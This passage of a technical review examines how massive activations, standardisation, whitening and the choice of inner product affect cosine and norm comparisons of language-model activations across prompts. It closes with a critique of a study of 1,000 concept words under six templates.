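### How a template can change the norm

The two massive activations of LLaMA2-13B, 1,264 and 781, both belong to the first token and by themselves give its vector a length of 1,486. The median magnitude in that layer is 0.4. If an ordinary token's 5,120 entries follow a normal distribution with that median magnitude, its vector has a length of about 42. If one template begins with the concept word and another mentions it later, the ratio between the word's two norms would therefore be about 35, whatever the word is.

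Delimiters cause the same problem when researchers read the state at the end of the prompt. In "Thinking of the following concept: violin." the final full stop is the first in the text, so in LLaMA2-7B it would have massive activations. If the researcher puts "You are a music teacher." in front, the first full stop is the one after "teacher", and the final one becomes an ordinary token. The norm at the last position would drop sharply, regardless of the new sentence's meaning.

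Averaging over all tokens dilutes the problem but doesn't remove it. In LLaMA2-13B, the first token of a 20-token prompt contributes a component of length 1,486/20, or about 74, to the average, which is longer than an ordinary vector. In a 40-token prompt, it contributes about 37. A longer template therefore shortens the average vector and changes its direction, even if every other token stays the same.

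The start-of-sequence token, which some tokenizers add before the text, can matter as much as the wording. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* that Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models had massive activations with this token and none without it. They also found massive activations at ordinary words, including "polished" and "cold", in some Gemma 3 models and Falcon-7B. Excluding the first token and punctuation is therefore not always enough, so a researcher has to check the values at the positions being compared.

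The cosine can also become almost insensitive to the prompt. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) found that by the end of Pythia-410M's training, three of the vector's 1,024 coordinates made up 99 per cent of its squared length at the position with the largest activations. If those three have the same values under two prompts, the cosine at that position cannot fall below 0.98, even if the other 1,021 all reverse their signs.

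### Newer models

How much of the 2021 result still holds depends on the model. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted the directions needed to explain most of the variance in each layer's activations. In GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, the number collapsed to very few in the middle layers. In BERT, Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, it declined gradually. The collapse coincided with extreme activation values. The largest activation in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

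Despite this contrast, Sun and colleagues did find massive activations in Llama-3-8B. Li and Subramani recorded activations only at the words they were studying, which probably left out most first tokens and delimiters. So at ordinary words in the middle of a sentence, a raw cosine from Llama depends less on single coordinates than one from Qwen2.5, but at the first token a few coordinates can dominate the cosine in both models.

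A coordinate with a maximum of 8,000 may be large at most tokens or at only a few, and the difference matters for standardisation. Suppose one token in a hundred has a value of 8,000 in some coordinate, while the rest vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Over all tokens, the coordinate has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 796. Standardising with these figures turns every ordinary value into about −0.1. The differences between ordinary tokens shrink to almost nothing, which in effect deletes the coordinate. The mean and standard deviation should therefore come from the same kind of position as the vectors being compared.

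Some models have no massive activations. Owen and colleagues used Sun and colleagues' definition and found none in one version of OLMo-2 7B.

### Causes

Several experiments suggest that the outliers come from the optimiser, the algorithm that updates a model's weights during training. Kaul and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with different optimisers and measured kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and rises with extreme ones. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with the related RMSProp and about 3 with plain gradient descent. Gradient descent also gave the worst model, so poor training might have explained the lack of outliers. They therefore designed a variant of Adam that computes its updates in rotated coordinates, and they report that it removed the outliers without making the model worse.

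They attribute the first token's role to a different cause, the requirement that attention weights add up to 1. A head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, and the first token is the only one that every later position can attend to. When Kaul and colleagues changed the formula to let the weights add up to less than 1, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46 to 4 per cent, but the outliers remained.

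McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero at each training step, limited the size of the largest values. In their 51-million-parameter model, the peak size was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient would roughly halve the peak. The training seed, which fixes the random starting weights, affected which coordinates became large. Three versions of Pythia-410M with different seeds had no overlap among their top three coordinates.

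A list of coordinates to exclude is therefore valid for only one trained model. Raw norms are also hard to compare between models, because they partly depend on training settings unrelated to the concept.

### Function

Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69 to 37 per cent. When they instead set the four values to their averages over other texts, performance did not change. They concluded that massive activations act as constant biases. Later tokens attend heavily to the positions that hold these activations and receive nearly the same update each time.

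Owen and colleagues repeated the test on many more models and found that the damage from zeroing varies widely:

| Model | Original perplexity | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

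They found no clear feature that separates the models that break from those that don't. In GPT-2, zeroing raised perplexity by less than 1 per cent, which fits the small effects that Timkey and van Schijndel saw in GPT-2's final layer. It would be wrong to extend the GPT-2 result to Llama or Mistral.

Researchers still dispute whether models need massive activations or merely acquire them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) splits the residual stream into a scratch stream and a protected stream, and the model makes its predictions only from the protected one. In models with 160 and 290 million parameters, the protected stream still developed a massive activation, which it should not have done if these activations arise only because one stream has to serve both as scratch space and as the basis for predictions. The activation's size at the first token was more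 than three times its average over all tokens. Vemula takes this as evidence that the model relies on the feature.

The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that reading. Another of the 290-million-parameter models, which normalised the query and key vectors in attention, predicted text about as well as the others, even though its top coordinate was only 0.13 times as large at the first token as on average. So training may readily produce the outlier even if the model doesn't need it. In the standard 290-million-parameter model, the top coordinate was as large at the first token as elsewhere, which makes it a rogue dimension rather than a massive activation.

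### Remedies and what they change

Standardisation gives every coordinate the same typical influence. In the second example at the start of this section, suppose the large coordinate has a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 25 over all prompts and words, while the other 999 have means of 0 and standard deviations of 1. The values 100 and 50 become +1 and −1. The cosine rises from 0.97 to 0.998 and the norm ratio from 0.56 to 1, which fairly describes two vectors that differ in one coordinate. For a concept direction, the means cancel, so only dividing by the standard deviations has an effect.

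The standard deviations should be computed over all conditions together. If each condition has its own, a prompt that doubles every deviation from the mean will appear to have no effect on length. Standardisation also magnifies coordinates that vary little, so one with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets as much weight as one with a standard deviation of 1, even if it contains only noise. It doesn't remove correlations between coordinates, which requires full whitening.

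Dropping the largest coordinates is simpler, but the result can depend on how many are dropped. In GPT-2's last layer, it jumps between dropping one and dropping three. Reporting each coordinate's contribution avoids that choice and leaves the vectors unchanged. Squared lengths and squared displacements are also sums over coordinates, so they can be split in the same way. In the second example, the large coordinate accounts for all of the squared displacement (2,500) and all of the fall in squared length (7,500).

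Choosing which positions to compare is a better way to handle massive activations. A researcher can use the same start-of-sequence token in every condition, put a few fixed words before the concept word so that it never comes first, and check each position against Sun and colleagues' definition. If the state comes from the last token of the prompt, the templates should also match in whether a full stop or newline occurs earlier.

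LLaMA2-7B depends on some of the coordinates that might be removed, and the next layer receives the whole vector, so a comparison that omits them no longer compares what the model uses. Timkey and van Schijndel call corrections such as standardisation a prerequisite for any similarity-based analysis, which is too strong if the question is how much the input to the next layer changed.

For a comparison across prompts, replacing the value with its mean is the relevant test, because it shows whether the model's predictions depend on the value's variation, whereas zeroing shows whether they depend on the value at all. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 over different texts, with a standard deviation of 141. By the same estimate as before, an ordinary vector in that model has a length of about 19, so the standard deviation alone is more than seven times that. Variation this large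 would hide any displacement measured at that position, yet replacing the activation with its mean left perplexity unchanged. Omitting such a coordinate from the comparison therefore loses little that affects the model's predictions.

That evidence covers only massive activations and average performance on ordinary text. A rogue dimension that moves from 100 to 50 between two particular prompts may still affect the answers to those prompts without changing average perplexity. A researcher can test this by setting the coordinate to its mean under both prompts and comparing the model's answers before and after. If the answers change, the coordinate belongs in the comparison, and its values of 100 and 50 describe the change better than a cosine of 0.97.

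## Whitening and the choice of inner product

Whitening removes the correlations that standardisation leaves, so that activations vary equally in every direction. Either correction can change an angle greatly. Suppose a model's activations have mean zero, a variance of 100 along the first coordinate, a variance of 1 along the second, and no correlation. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. Here, whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, 10 for the first and 1 for the second, which gives (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1). Their cosine is (0.01 − 1)/1.01 = −0.98, so the angle between them becomes 168.6°.

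Both cosines are correct, but they weight the two directions differently. Some researchers argue that we have no special reason to prefer the ordinary Euclidean weighting.

### Whitening as a different inner product

Let μ be the mean of the activations and Σ their covariance matrix. Whitening replaces each vector x with W(x − μ), where W is any matrix with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. The dot product of two whitened vectors is then

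(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ),

and dividing it by the whitened lengths gives the Mahalanobis cosine. The possible choices of W differ only by a rotation, so they all give the same cosines and lengths. For displacements and concept directions, μ cancels.

An inner product has the form aᵀMb, where the matrix M sets the weight of each direction. The Euclidean dot product uses the identity matrix for M, and whitening uses the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹.

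The choice of inner product also affects norm ratios. The vectors (20, 0) and (20, 15) have an angle of 36.9° and a norm ratio of 1.25. If they are already centred and the variances are 100 and 1, whitening gives (2, 0) and (2, 15), with an angle of 82.4° and a ratio of 7.6. If the variances are 1 and 100 instead, the angle is 4.3° and the ratio is 1.003. Whitening measures the displacement relative to the usual variation in its direction, so the same 15 units are 15 standard deviations in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

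### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argued that training doesn't determine the right inner product. A language model represents the context by a final vector λ and each token y in the vocabulary by an output vector γ(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix and β any constant vector, leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the two matrices cancel in the dot product and β adds the same amount to every token's score. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for every A, even though A can change the angles between output vectors.

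Park, Choe and Veitch therefore use meaning to choose the inner product. They treat a concept as something that can change in a word while everything else stays the same, such as the change from male to female between "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Male to female and English to French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English to French and English to Russian are not separable. A causal inner product puts the directions of causally separable concepts at right angles.

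Finding enough concept directions to construct such an inner product would be impractical, so the paper also assumes that the values of a random vocabulary token on two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Knowing that a random word is French, for example, does little to help us predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption leads to M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse covariance matrix of the output vectors. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which applies the method to language concepts, gives an equivalent procedure of whitening the output vectors and then taking ordinary dot products.

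These conditions don't fix the relative scale of the concept axes, which affects how far a vector appears to turn. Suppose two separable concepts lie along the two axes, and a vector moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1), a turn of 45°. Stretching the second axis threefold makes the turn 71.6°, and shrinking it threefold makes it 18.4°, though the axes stay at right angles. The paper's theorem leaves this scaling open through a diagonal matrix with unspecified positive entries, and setting that matrix to the identity gives Cov(γ)⁻¹. Causal separability can therefore justify an angle of 90° between two concepts, but not, alone, the claim that a prompt turned a direction by 45° rather than 18°.

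### Tests in Llama and Gemma

Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, including verb forms, plurals, word frequency and four pairs of languages. They estimated each concept's direction by averaging the differences between 4 to 63 pairs of output vectors. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, such as "bus" and "seats", the differences for individual pairs aligned with the average of the other pairs better than those for random word pairs did. Under the causal inner product, most concepts were nearly orthogonal, while related ones, such as the verb forms, had larger inner products.

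Near-orthogonality is weak evidence, because unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. A follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. The blog post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* similarly objects that the geometry this paper predicts appears almost everywhere, including where it should not.

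Plain cosines also worked surprisingly well in LLaMA-2, where most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the Euclidean inner product too. Park, Choe and Veitch suggest this may be because initialisation or training favors output vectors with roughly equal variance in all directions. If the variance is exactly equal in all directions, the Euclidean and causal inner products give identical angles. The two did differ for some concepts. Word frequency had high Euclidean inner products with many separable concepts, and the causal inner product reduced them. English to French had low Euclidean inner products with the other language pairs, but high causal inner products with French to German and French to Spanish.

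In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still captured the relations between concepts, but the Euclidean one did not. The paper mentions as a possible reason that Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output tokens. The two inner products may therefore disagree in another model even though they agreed in LLaMA-2, but computing both sets of cosines is easy.

An intervention gave stronger evidence that the estimated directions affect the model's predictions. Park, Choe and Veitch multiplied the male-to-female direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ and added increasing amounts of the result to the final vector for "Long live the". The most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", while the odds of "King" against "king" stayed about the same.

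### From output vectors to activation vectors

Comparisons across prompts use activation vectors, which belong to the same side of the model as λ, not γ. On that side the weights are inverted. Since a concept's direction in λ is Cov(γ)⁻¹ times its direction in γ, the same inner product becomes

λ₁ᵀ Cov(γ) λ₂.

A researcher who whitens activations divides by the activations' own variances. The causal inner product instead multiplies by the variances of the output vectors. If both sets of vectors happen to have variances of 100 and 1, the two methods give opposite answers for (1, 1) and (1, −1):

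| Inner product for activation vectors | Weights of the two coordinates | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 1 and 1 | 0 | 90° |
| Whitening | 0.01 and 1 | −0.98 | 168.6° |
| Causal | 100 and 1 | 0.98 | 11.4° |

Adding a vector δ to λ changes the score of token y by δ·γ(y). For two such vectors, δ₁ᵀCov(γ)δ₂ is the covariance of their score changes across the vocabulary, so the causal cosine is the correlation between those changes. A value of 0.98 means that the two vectors raise and lower nearly the same tokens.

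This holds only for the final vector. Park, Choe and Veitch say they do not address the activations of intermediate layers, where most prompt comparisons take place. All layers add to one residual stream, which gives some reason to use the same coordinates throughout. But a middle layer's vector passes through the later layers, which may turn a small component into a large effect on the output. The vector at "violin" also contains information that attention will carry to later positions, and Cov(γ) reflects only effects on the next token. Using Cov(γ) in a middle layer therefore assumes that the remaining layers roughly preserve the geometry.

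The method starts from word pairs, but some concepts don't have them. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness, for example, does not correspond to specific pairs of tokens.

### Coordinates that the next layer can undo

Cain (2026) argues in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that the cosine between two hidden vectors is a property of the chosen coordinates and not of the function the network computes. If the next layer computes Wh from a hidden vector h, we can replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ for any invertible matrix D. The product is still Wh, so the network's outputs stay the same, but the cosines between hidden vectors generally change.

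If all such changes count as equivalent, only angles of 0° and 180° keep their meaning. Some D can turn any two non-parallel vectors into any other non-parallel pair, so an angle of 10° can become 170°. If only rotations count as equivalent, all angles keep their meaning. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out more generally that versions of the hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as the same.

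Cain tested the argument on two small image classifiers by inserting a matrix D before the last layer and undoing it in that layer's weights, which left all predictions unchanged. The cosine between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average in a network that recognises digits, and by 0.05 in a convolutional network. In the convolutional network, a matrix that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another gave about 37 per cent of the images a different nearest neighbour. In the digit network, about 16 per cent of the ten nearest neighbours changed. Cain puts this figure at roughly 28 per cent, but that misreads the Jaccard overlap of 0.72, which means that two sets of ten share about 8.4 members.

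In both networks, only a linear classifier followed the altered layer. A transformer's residual stream is different because of normalisation. Llama models divide the vector by the root mean square of its entries before each attention and feed-forward step, and that number is proportional to the vector's Euclidean length. The additions in the stream are not an obstacle, because the sums still match if we apply the same D at every layer and adjust all the weights that read from the stream or write to it.

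If D doubles the first coordinate, h = (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes Dh = (6, 4), which has length 7.21. After normalisation, the next weights can halve the first coordinate to reverse D, but the result is 5/7.21 = 0.69 times as long as it should be. For h = (4, 3), the factor is 5/8.54 = 0.59. Because the factor depends on the input, no fixed change to the weights can correct it. Only rotations and reflections, possibly combined with a uniform rescaling, avoid this problem, and they leave every cosine and norm ratio unchanged. GPT-2's normalisation first subtracts the average of the entries, which discards one direction, but the same restriction applies to the remaining directions.

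Cain names normalisation layers and residual pathways as a limitation of the study. They substantially weaken the argument as applied to the residual stream, where cosines and norm ratios are properties of the model and not of an arbitrary description of it. The argument remains strong for vectors followed only by linear steps, such as the value vectors inside an attention head and the final vector after the last normalisation. This is why the invariance in Park, Choe and Veitch's paper holds for that final vector.

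Even after normalisation, the Euclidean angle between two vectors doesn't measure how much they differ in meaning. Every attention head and feed-forward network multiplies the normalised vector by its own weights, which amplify some directions and shrink others almost to zero. Two prompts may give vectors 30° apart that one head maps to nearly the same vector and another maps to nearly opposite vectors.

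### Evidence on whether whitening changes results

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, examined how whitening affects the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), a common measure of bias. The test compares cosines to find out, for example, whether musical instruments are more closely associated with pleasant words than weapons are. They ran ten such tests on seven models, including GPT-2, BERT and two older systems with fixed word vectors. After whitening, 12 of the 70 results lost significance and 10 gained it. In GPT-2, whitening changed the effect size for instruments and weapons from −0.87 to 1.05, where a negative value would mean that weapons have the more pleasant associations.

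Ono and colleagues also compared cosines with human similarity ratings, because a change in significance doesn't show which result is better. Whitening raised GPT-2's rank correlation with ratings of 353 word pairs from 0.263 to 0.620. On a benchmark of sentence pairs, however, it lowered BERT's correlation from 0.633 to 0.578, and the two models trained specifically for sentence similarity also got worse. Whitening helped most where the baseline cosine was extreme, as in GPT-2 (0.997). The study compares only raw and fully whitened vectors, so it can't show how much of the gain centring alone would have produced.

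Toro-Hernández, Vieira Filho and Cabral-Carvalho (2026), in *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space*, repeated their analysis with whitened vectors and found only minor differences, so they put those results in an appendix. They studied how people move between ideas when listing words or the properties of objects, and compared groups that included healthy people and patients with Parkinson's disease. They used an embedding model to turn each growing list into a series of vectors, from which they computed distances and other measures.

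The two findings are compatible. Toro-Hernández and colleagues compared groups of people, and a distortion that affects all groups alike mostly cancels out. The association tests depend on a few short word lists, some with only six words, and uneven variance can affect each list differently. A comparison of one concept across prompts resembles the association tests in this respect, although neither study made that comparison.

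### What the length of a whitened vector measures

The squared length of a whitened vector is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean. This is the sum of the squares of its distances from the mean in each direction, measured in standard deviations. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, studied this length in models that encode images and captions. In one model with 768 dimensions, the 95 directions with the most variance accounted for 66 per cent of the squared length before whitening and 12 per cent afterwards. The second figure is 95/768, because every whitened direction contributes equally on average.

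They found that the whitened length mainly measures how unusual an input is. In the six models they tested, its rank correlation with the average distance to an input's 20 nearest neighbours was between 0.70 and 0.93. For the raw length, the correlation was between −0.66 and −0.09. Unusual images therefore tended to have short raw vectors but long whitened ones. If language models behave the same way, an unusual prompt could give a norm ratio below 1 before whitening and above 1 after it. Neither ratio would then show that the concept itself had become weaker or stronger.

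Like standardisation, whitening needs to use the same mean and covariance for every prompt. If each prompt's activations are whitened with their own mean and covariance, their average squared length equals the number of dimensions, so the typical norm ratio between prompts is 1 whatever the data.

### Samples, noise and reference text

A covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a few hundred prompts are far too few to estimate it. With 300 vectors, the estimated variance is zero in most directions. If the researcher whitens the 300 vectors in the directions with nonzero variance, every pair generally has a cosine of −1/299. Two vectors for "violin" then look as different as a vector for "violin" and one for "submarine", regardless of how the model represents these concepts.

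Having more samples than dimensions doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices, 10,000 independent samples in 4,096 dimensions give estimated variances from about 0.13 to 2.69. Whitening then stretches some directions by a factor of up to 2.8 because of sampling error alone. Ono and colleagues used up to 100,000 samples for models with at most 768 dimensions, which narrows the range to 0.83 to 1.18.

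The usual remedy is to add a constant ε to every variance before inverting the matrix, but the size of ε can determine the result. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, the cosine after whitening is −0.96 with ε = 1, −0.33 with ε = 100 and −0.005 with ε = 10,000. Ono and colleagues set ε to 0.001 and did not test other values.

Even a perfectly known covariance matrix can amplify noise. Suppose activations in 4,096 dimensions have a variance of 100 in 40 directions and 0.1 in the others, and a researcher estimates a concept direction from 200 examples with the property and 200 without. The error in each direction has a variance of 1/200 + 1/200 = 0.01 times the variance of the activations. The squared length of the whole error is about 44 before whitening and 41 after. Two independent estimates of a direction with squared length s² and squared error e² have a cosine of about s²/(s²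 + e²), so the effect of whitening depends on where the concept lies:

| True difference between the class means | Cosine of two estimates, raw | Cosine of two estimates, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units in a high-variance direction | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 2 units in a low-variance direction | 0.08 | 0.49 |

In the top row, whitening makes two estimates of the same direction under the same prompt look almost unrelated. In the bottom row, it recovers a concept that the raw noise hid. Low-variance directions can contain real information. When Ahnouch and Elaachak used whitened lengths to tell one image collection from others, the low-variance directions alone scored 0.973 in one model, compared with 0.974 for all directions. The high-variance directions alone scored 0.167, where 0.5 is chance.

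The whitened result also depends on the text used to estimate the covariance. Suppose two prompts shift every activation by +2 and −2 along a direction in which ordinary text has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the covariance comes from ordinary text, the whitened shifts are +20 and −20. If it comes from the two prompts together, the shift supplies most of the variance, and the whitened values are about +1 and −1. Using ordinary text measures how unusual the shift is in such text, while using the prompts measures the shift against the variation they create. Ono and colleagues used Wikipedia text and did not test other sources. They recommend reporting both raw and whitened results in bias audits. Doing the same in a prompt comparison would let readers see how much of a reported angle comes from the whitening.

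## A thousand concept words under six prompt templates

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu and colleagues measured how far the activation vectors of about 1,000 words move when the prompt changes, without standardising or whitening the vectors. They conclude that each word moves in its own direction and by its own amount, and that no single direction dominates. But their figures imply that roughly half of the movement is the same for every word.

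### Models, words and templates

The study covers 23 open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2, DeepSeek and Pythia families, ranging from 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. It uses only base models, which are trained just to predict text, because later training to follow instructions might shift the representations. The results for individual words come from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

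Hu and colleagues chose the words by concreteness and lexical density. Concreteness comes from human ratings, in which "belief" scores 1.19 and "carpet" 4.96. They measure lexical density, or how crowded a word's semantic neighbourhood is, as the average cosine between the word's Word2Vec vector and those of other words. They balanced the selection so that the two properties were almost uncorrelated (−0.018).

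Each word appeared in six templates, always followed by a full stop:

| Template | Text before the word | Tokens before the word |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Thinking of the following concept: | 6 |
| Category | Thinking of the conceptual category of | 6 |
| Perception | Thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of | 8 |
| Situation | Thinking of a typical situation involving | 6 |
| Affect | Thinking of the feelings and associations evoked by | 8 |
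| Knowledge | Thinking of general world knowledge about | 6 |

The token counts assume one token for each word and punctuation mark, though some tokenizers will split the longer words. Hu and colleagues read the vectors at the word's position, at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of each model's depth, and base their main conclusions on the two deeper points.

### Displacement length and directional deviation

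For each word and framing, Hu and colleagues first compute the normalised displacement magnitude, the length of the displacement divided by the length of the neutral vector. This measure depends on both the angle and the norm ratio, which they don't report separately, so a word whose vector "moved more" may have turned further or changed more in norm.

Their second measure, directional deviation, is the angle between a word's displacement and the mean direction of all the displacements under the same template. To find the mean direction, they scale each displacement to length 1 and take the Fréchet mean, which is the direction with the smallest average squared angle to all of them. The spherical variance is the average squared directional deviation over all words.

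Suppose two words have displacements (3, 4) and (3, −4), and their neutral vectors have lengths 20 and 25. Both displacements have length 5, so dividing by the neutral lengths gives normalised magnitudes of 0.25 and 0.20. The mean direction is (1, 0), and each displacement is 53° (0.93 radians) from it, so the spherical variance is 0.86 rad².

### Correlations with density and concreteness

Hu and colleagues computed rank correlations between the two measures and the two word properties. These are the ranges over the four models:

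| Correlation | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and magnitude | −0.32 to −0.28 | −0.32 to −0.27 | −0.31 to −0.22 |
| Concreteness and magnitude | −0.13 to −0.07 | −0.07 to 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.22 |
| Density and deviation | −0.23 to −0.11 | −0.22 to −0.15 | −0.16 to −0.10 |
| Concreteness and deviation | −0.41 to −0.22 | −0.32 to −0.23 | −0.28 to −0.21 |

Words in dense neighbourhoods moved less at every depth, and concrete words stayed closer to the mean direction. The correlation between concreteness and magnitude changed sign with depth, so a researcher who looked at a single layer could report either a positive or a negative one. At a quarter of the depth, concrete words moved slightly less than abstract ones in all four models, and at three quarters they moved slightly more. At half the depth, the correlation was positive in Llama and Gemma, negative in Ministral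 and not significant in Qwen.

With about 1,000 words, even a correlation of 0.07 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The strongest correlation in the table, −0.41, accounts for 17 per cent of the variance in ranks, and those between density and magnitude account for 5 to 10 per cent. These patterns are real, but they leave most of the difference between words unexplained.

The directional deviation compares one word with the other words under the same template, so it doesn't measure how much a word's direction varies across framings. A word that moved in the same unusual direction under all five templates would have a high deviation and no variability. Hu and colleagues nevertheless interpret the concreteness results to mean that abstract concepts move in more variable directions across framings. Testing this would require comparing each word's five displacements with one another.

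The density result has a similar problem. Density is an average of cosines, which equals the dot product of a word's unit vector with the average of all the unit vectors. It therefore measures how closely the word's vector aligns with the average direction of the Word2Vec vectors. That alignment may depend more on the word's frequency or the kind of text it appears in than on how many words have similar meanings.

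### How much of the movement all words share

The claim that no single direction dominates is based on two measures. Across the four models and three depths, the spherical variance ranged from 0.43 to 0.75 rad², and the leading variance ratio, the share of variance along the first principal component, ranged from 0.073 to 0.146. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them, so no component accounted for more than about 15 per cent of the variance.

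But the spherical variance shows strong agreement between words. Its square root gives a typical angle of 38° to 50° between a word's displacement and the mean direction. Displacements in random directions would be about 90° from the mean direction, with a spherical variance of 2.47, as Hu and colleagues note.

When a displacement is scaled to length 1 and lies at an angle θ to the mean direction, cos²θ is the share of its squared length along that direction. This share is 0.63 at 38° and 0.42 at 50°. The angle varies between words, but the shape of the cosine curve means that this variation can only raise the average share. At least 42 to 63 per cent of the squared length of the scaled displacements therefore lies along one direction. By the same reasoning, the displacements of two different words have an average cosine of at least about 0.42 to 0.63, far above the value for random directions.

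Hu and colleagues' appendix defines the variance ratio by the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the scaled displacements. Calculating a covariance matrix starts by subtracting the mean, so the ratio misses this shared movement. The reported values confirm that the mean was subtracted, because the leading ratio would otherwise have to be at least 0.42.

After the mean displacement is subtracted, the leading variance ratio can be tiny even when all words move almost identically. Suppose each of 1,000 words moves 10 units along a common direction and 1 unit along a perpendicular direction of its own. The common direction accounts for 100 of the 101 units of squared length, and every displacement is within 6° of it. Subtracting the mean removes the common movement and leaves the variance split evenly among the words' individual directions, so the leading variance ratio is 0.001.

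In the real data, subtracting the mean leaves at most 58 per cent of the squared length. The first component of this remainder accounts for at most 14.6 per cent of it, or about 8.5 per cent of the total. The mean direction therefore accounts for at least about five times as much of the squared length as any direction perpendicular to it. The claim that "no single direction dominates" holds only for the differences between words, after their shared shift is removed.

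Hu and colleagues also describe adding a single vector to steer a model as a useful approximation that discards a structured remainder, which is a better summary of their data. Because adding the same vector to every word leaves all distances between words unchanged, the shared shift also helps explain how a prompt can move every word while leaving the relations between words mostly intact. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) had found this pattern for number concepts across tasks in *The Representational Geometry of Number*. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, fitted maps between whole sets of activations under different instructions and likewise found that a common shift explained the largest share of the change.

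### Template length, position and wording

The shared shift may come from the framing, the word's position or the grammar of the template. Placing the word just before the final full stop does little to control for position, because only the tokens before the word can affect its vector. According to the table, "violin" is the seventh token in the neutral template and three of the framings, but the ninth in the perception and affect templates.

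All the models in the study encode position with rotary embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors inside attention by an amount that depends on the token's position. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) isolated the effect of position by repeating identical content 64 times. The model's vectors still differed between repetitions, and the differences grew through the layers.

Two extra tokens may still have only a small effect. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each activation vector into a global mean, a part for its position, a part for its context and a remainder. The position parts formed a smooth curve, often a spiral, so neighbouring positions should have similar position parts. Three of the five framings are also about as long as the neutral template, and comparing them with the two longer ones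 would be an easy way to check the effect of length.

The token just before the word is probably a more serious confound. In the neutral template it is a colon, which introduces the word as an item to consider. In the framing templates it is "of", "involving", "by" or "about", which makes the word part of a phrase. This change is the same for all 1,000 words, so it would contribute to the shared shift even if the framing itself had no effect.

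The colon also affects all five comparisons, because every displacement starts from the same neutral vector. Suppose the word's vectors under the neutral template and two framings are a, b and c, and that they are mutually perpendicular and equally long, so the framings have nothing in common. The displacements b − a and c − a still have a cosine of 0.5, because both contain −a. Hu and colleagues report that their correlations hold in all five framings, but these are not five independent confirmations, because a peculiarity of the neutral template would appear in each.

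Their other analyses have stronger controls. To study how one concept varies across ordinary text, they took 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 40 words, balanced the word's position and excluded words at the start of a sentence. To test whether models arrange concepts alike, they shuffled words between the six templates. They used neither control for the displacements. However, the templates make massive activations at the concept word's position less likely, because the word never comes first and no full stop precedes it.

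Words that the tokenizer splits also complicate the comparison, because averaging over a word's tokens preserves any shift they share but partly cancels their differences. If each token's displacement consists of a shared part and an unrelated individual part of equal length, a one-token word deviates from the mean direction by 45° and a two-token word by only 35°. Hu and colleagues balanced concreteness against density but describe no control for token count or word frequency, and either could contribute to the correlations.

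### Subtracting the average displacement

Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, gave five base models lists of four words from one concept, such as sports. They measured the displacement of the last word's vector from its vector when the word appeared alone. They attributed the average displacement over many lists and concepts to position and subtracted it from each displacement.

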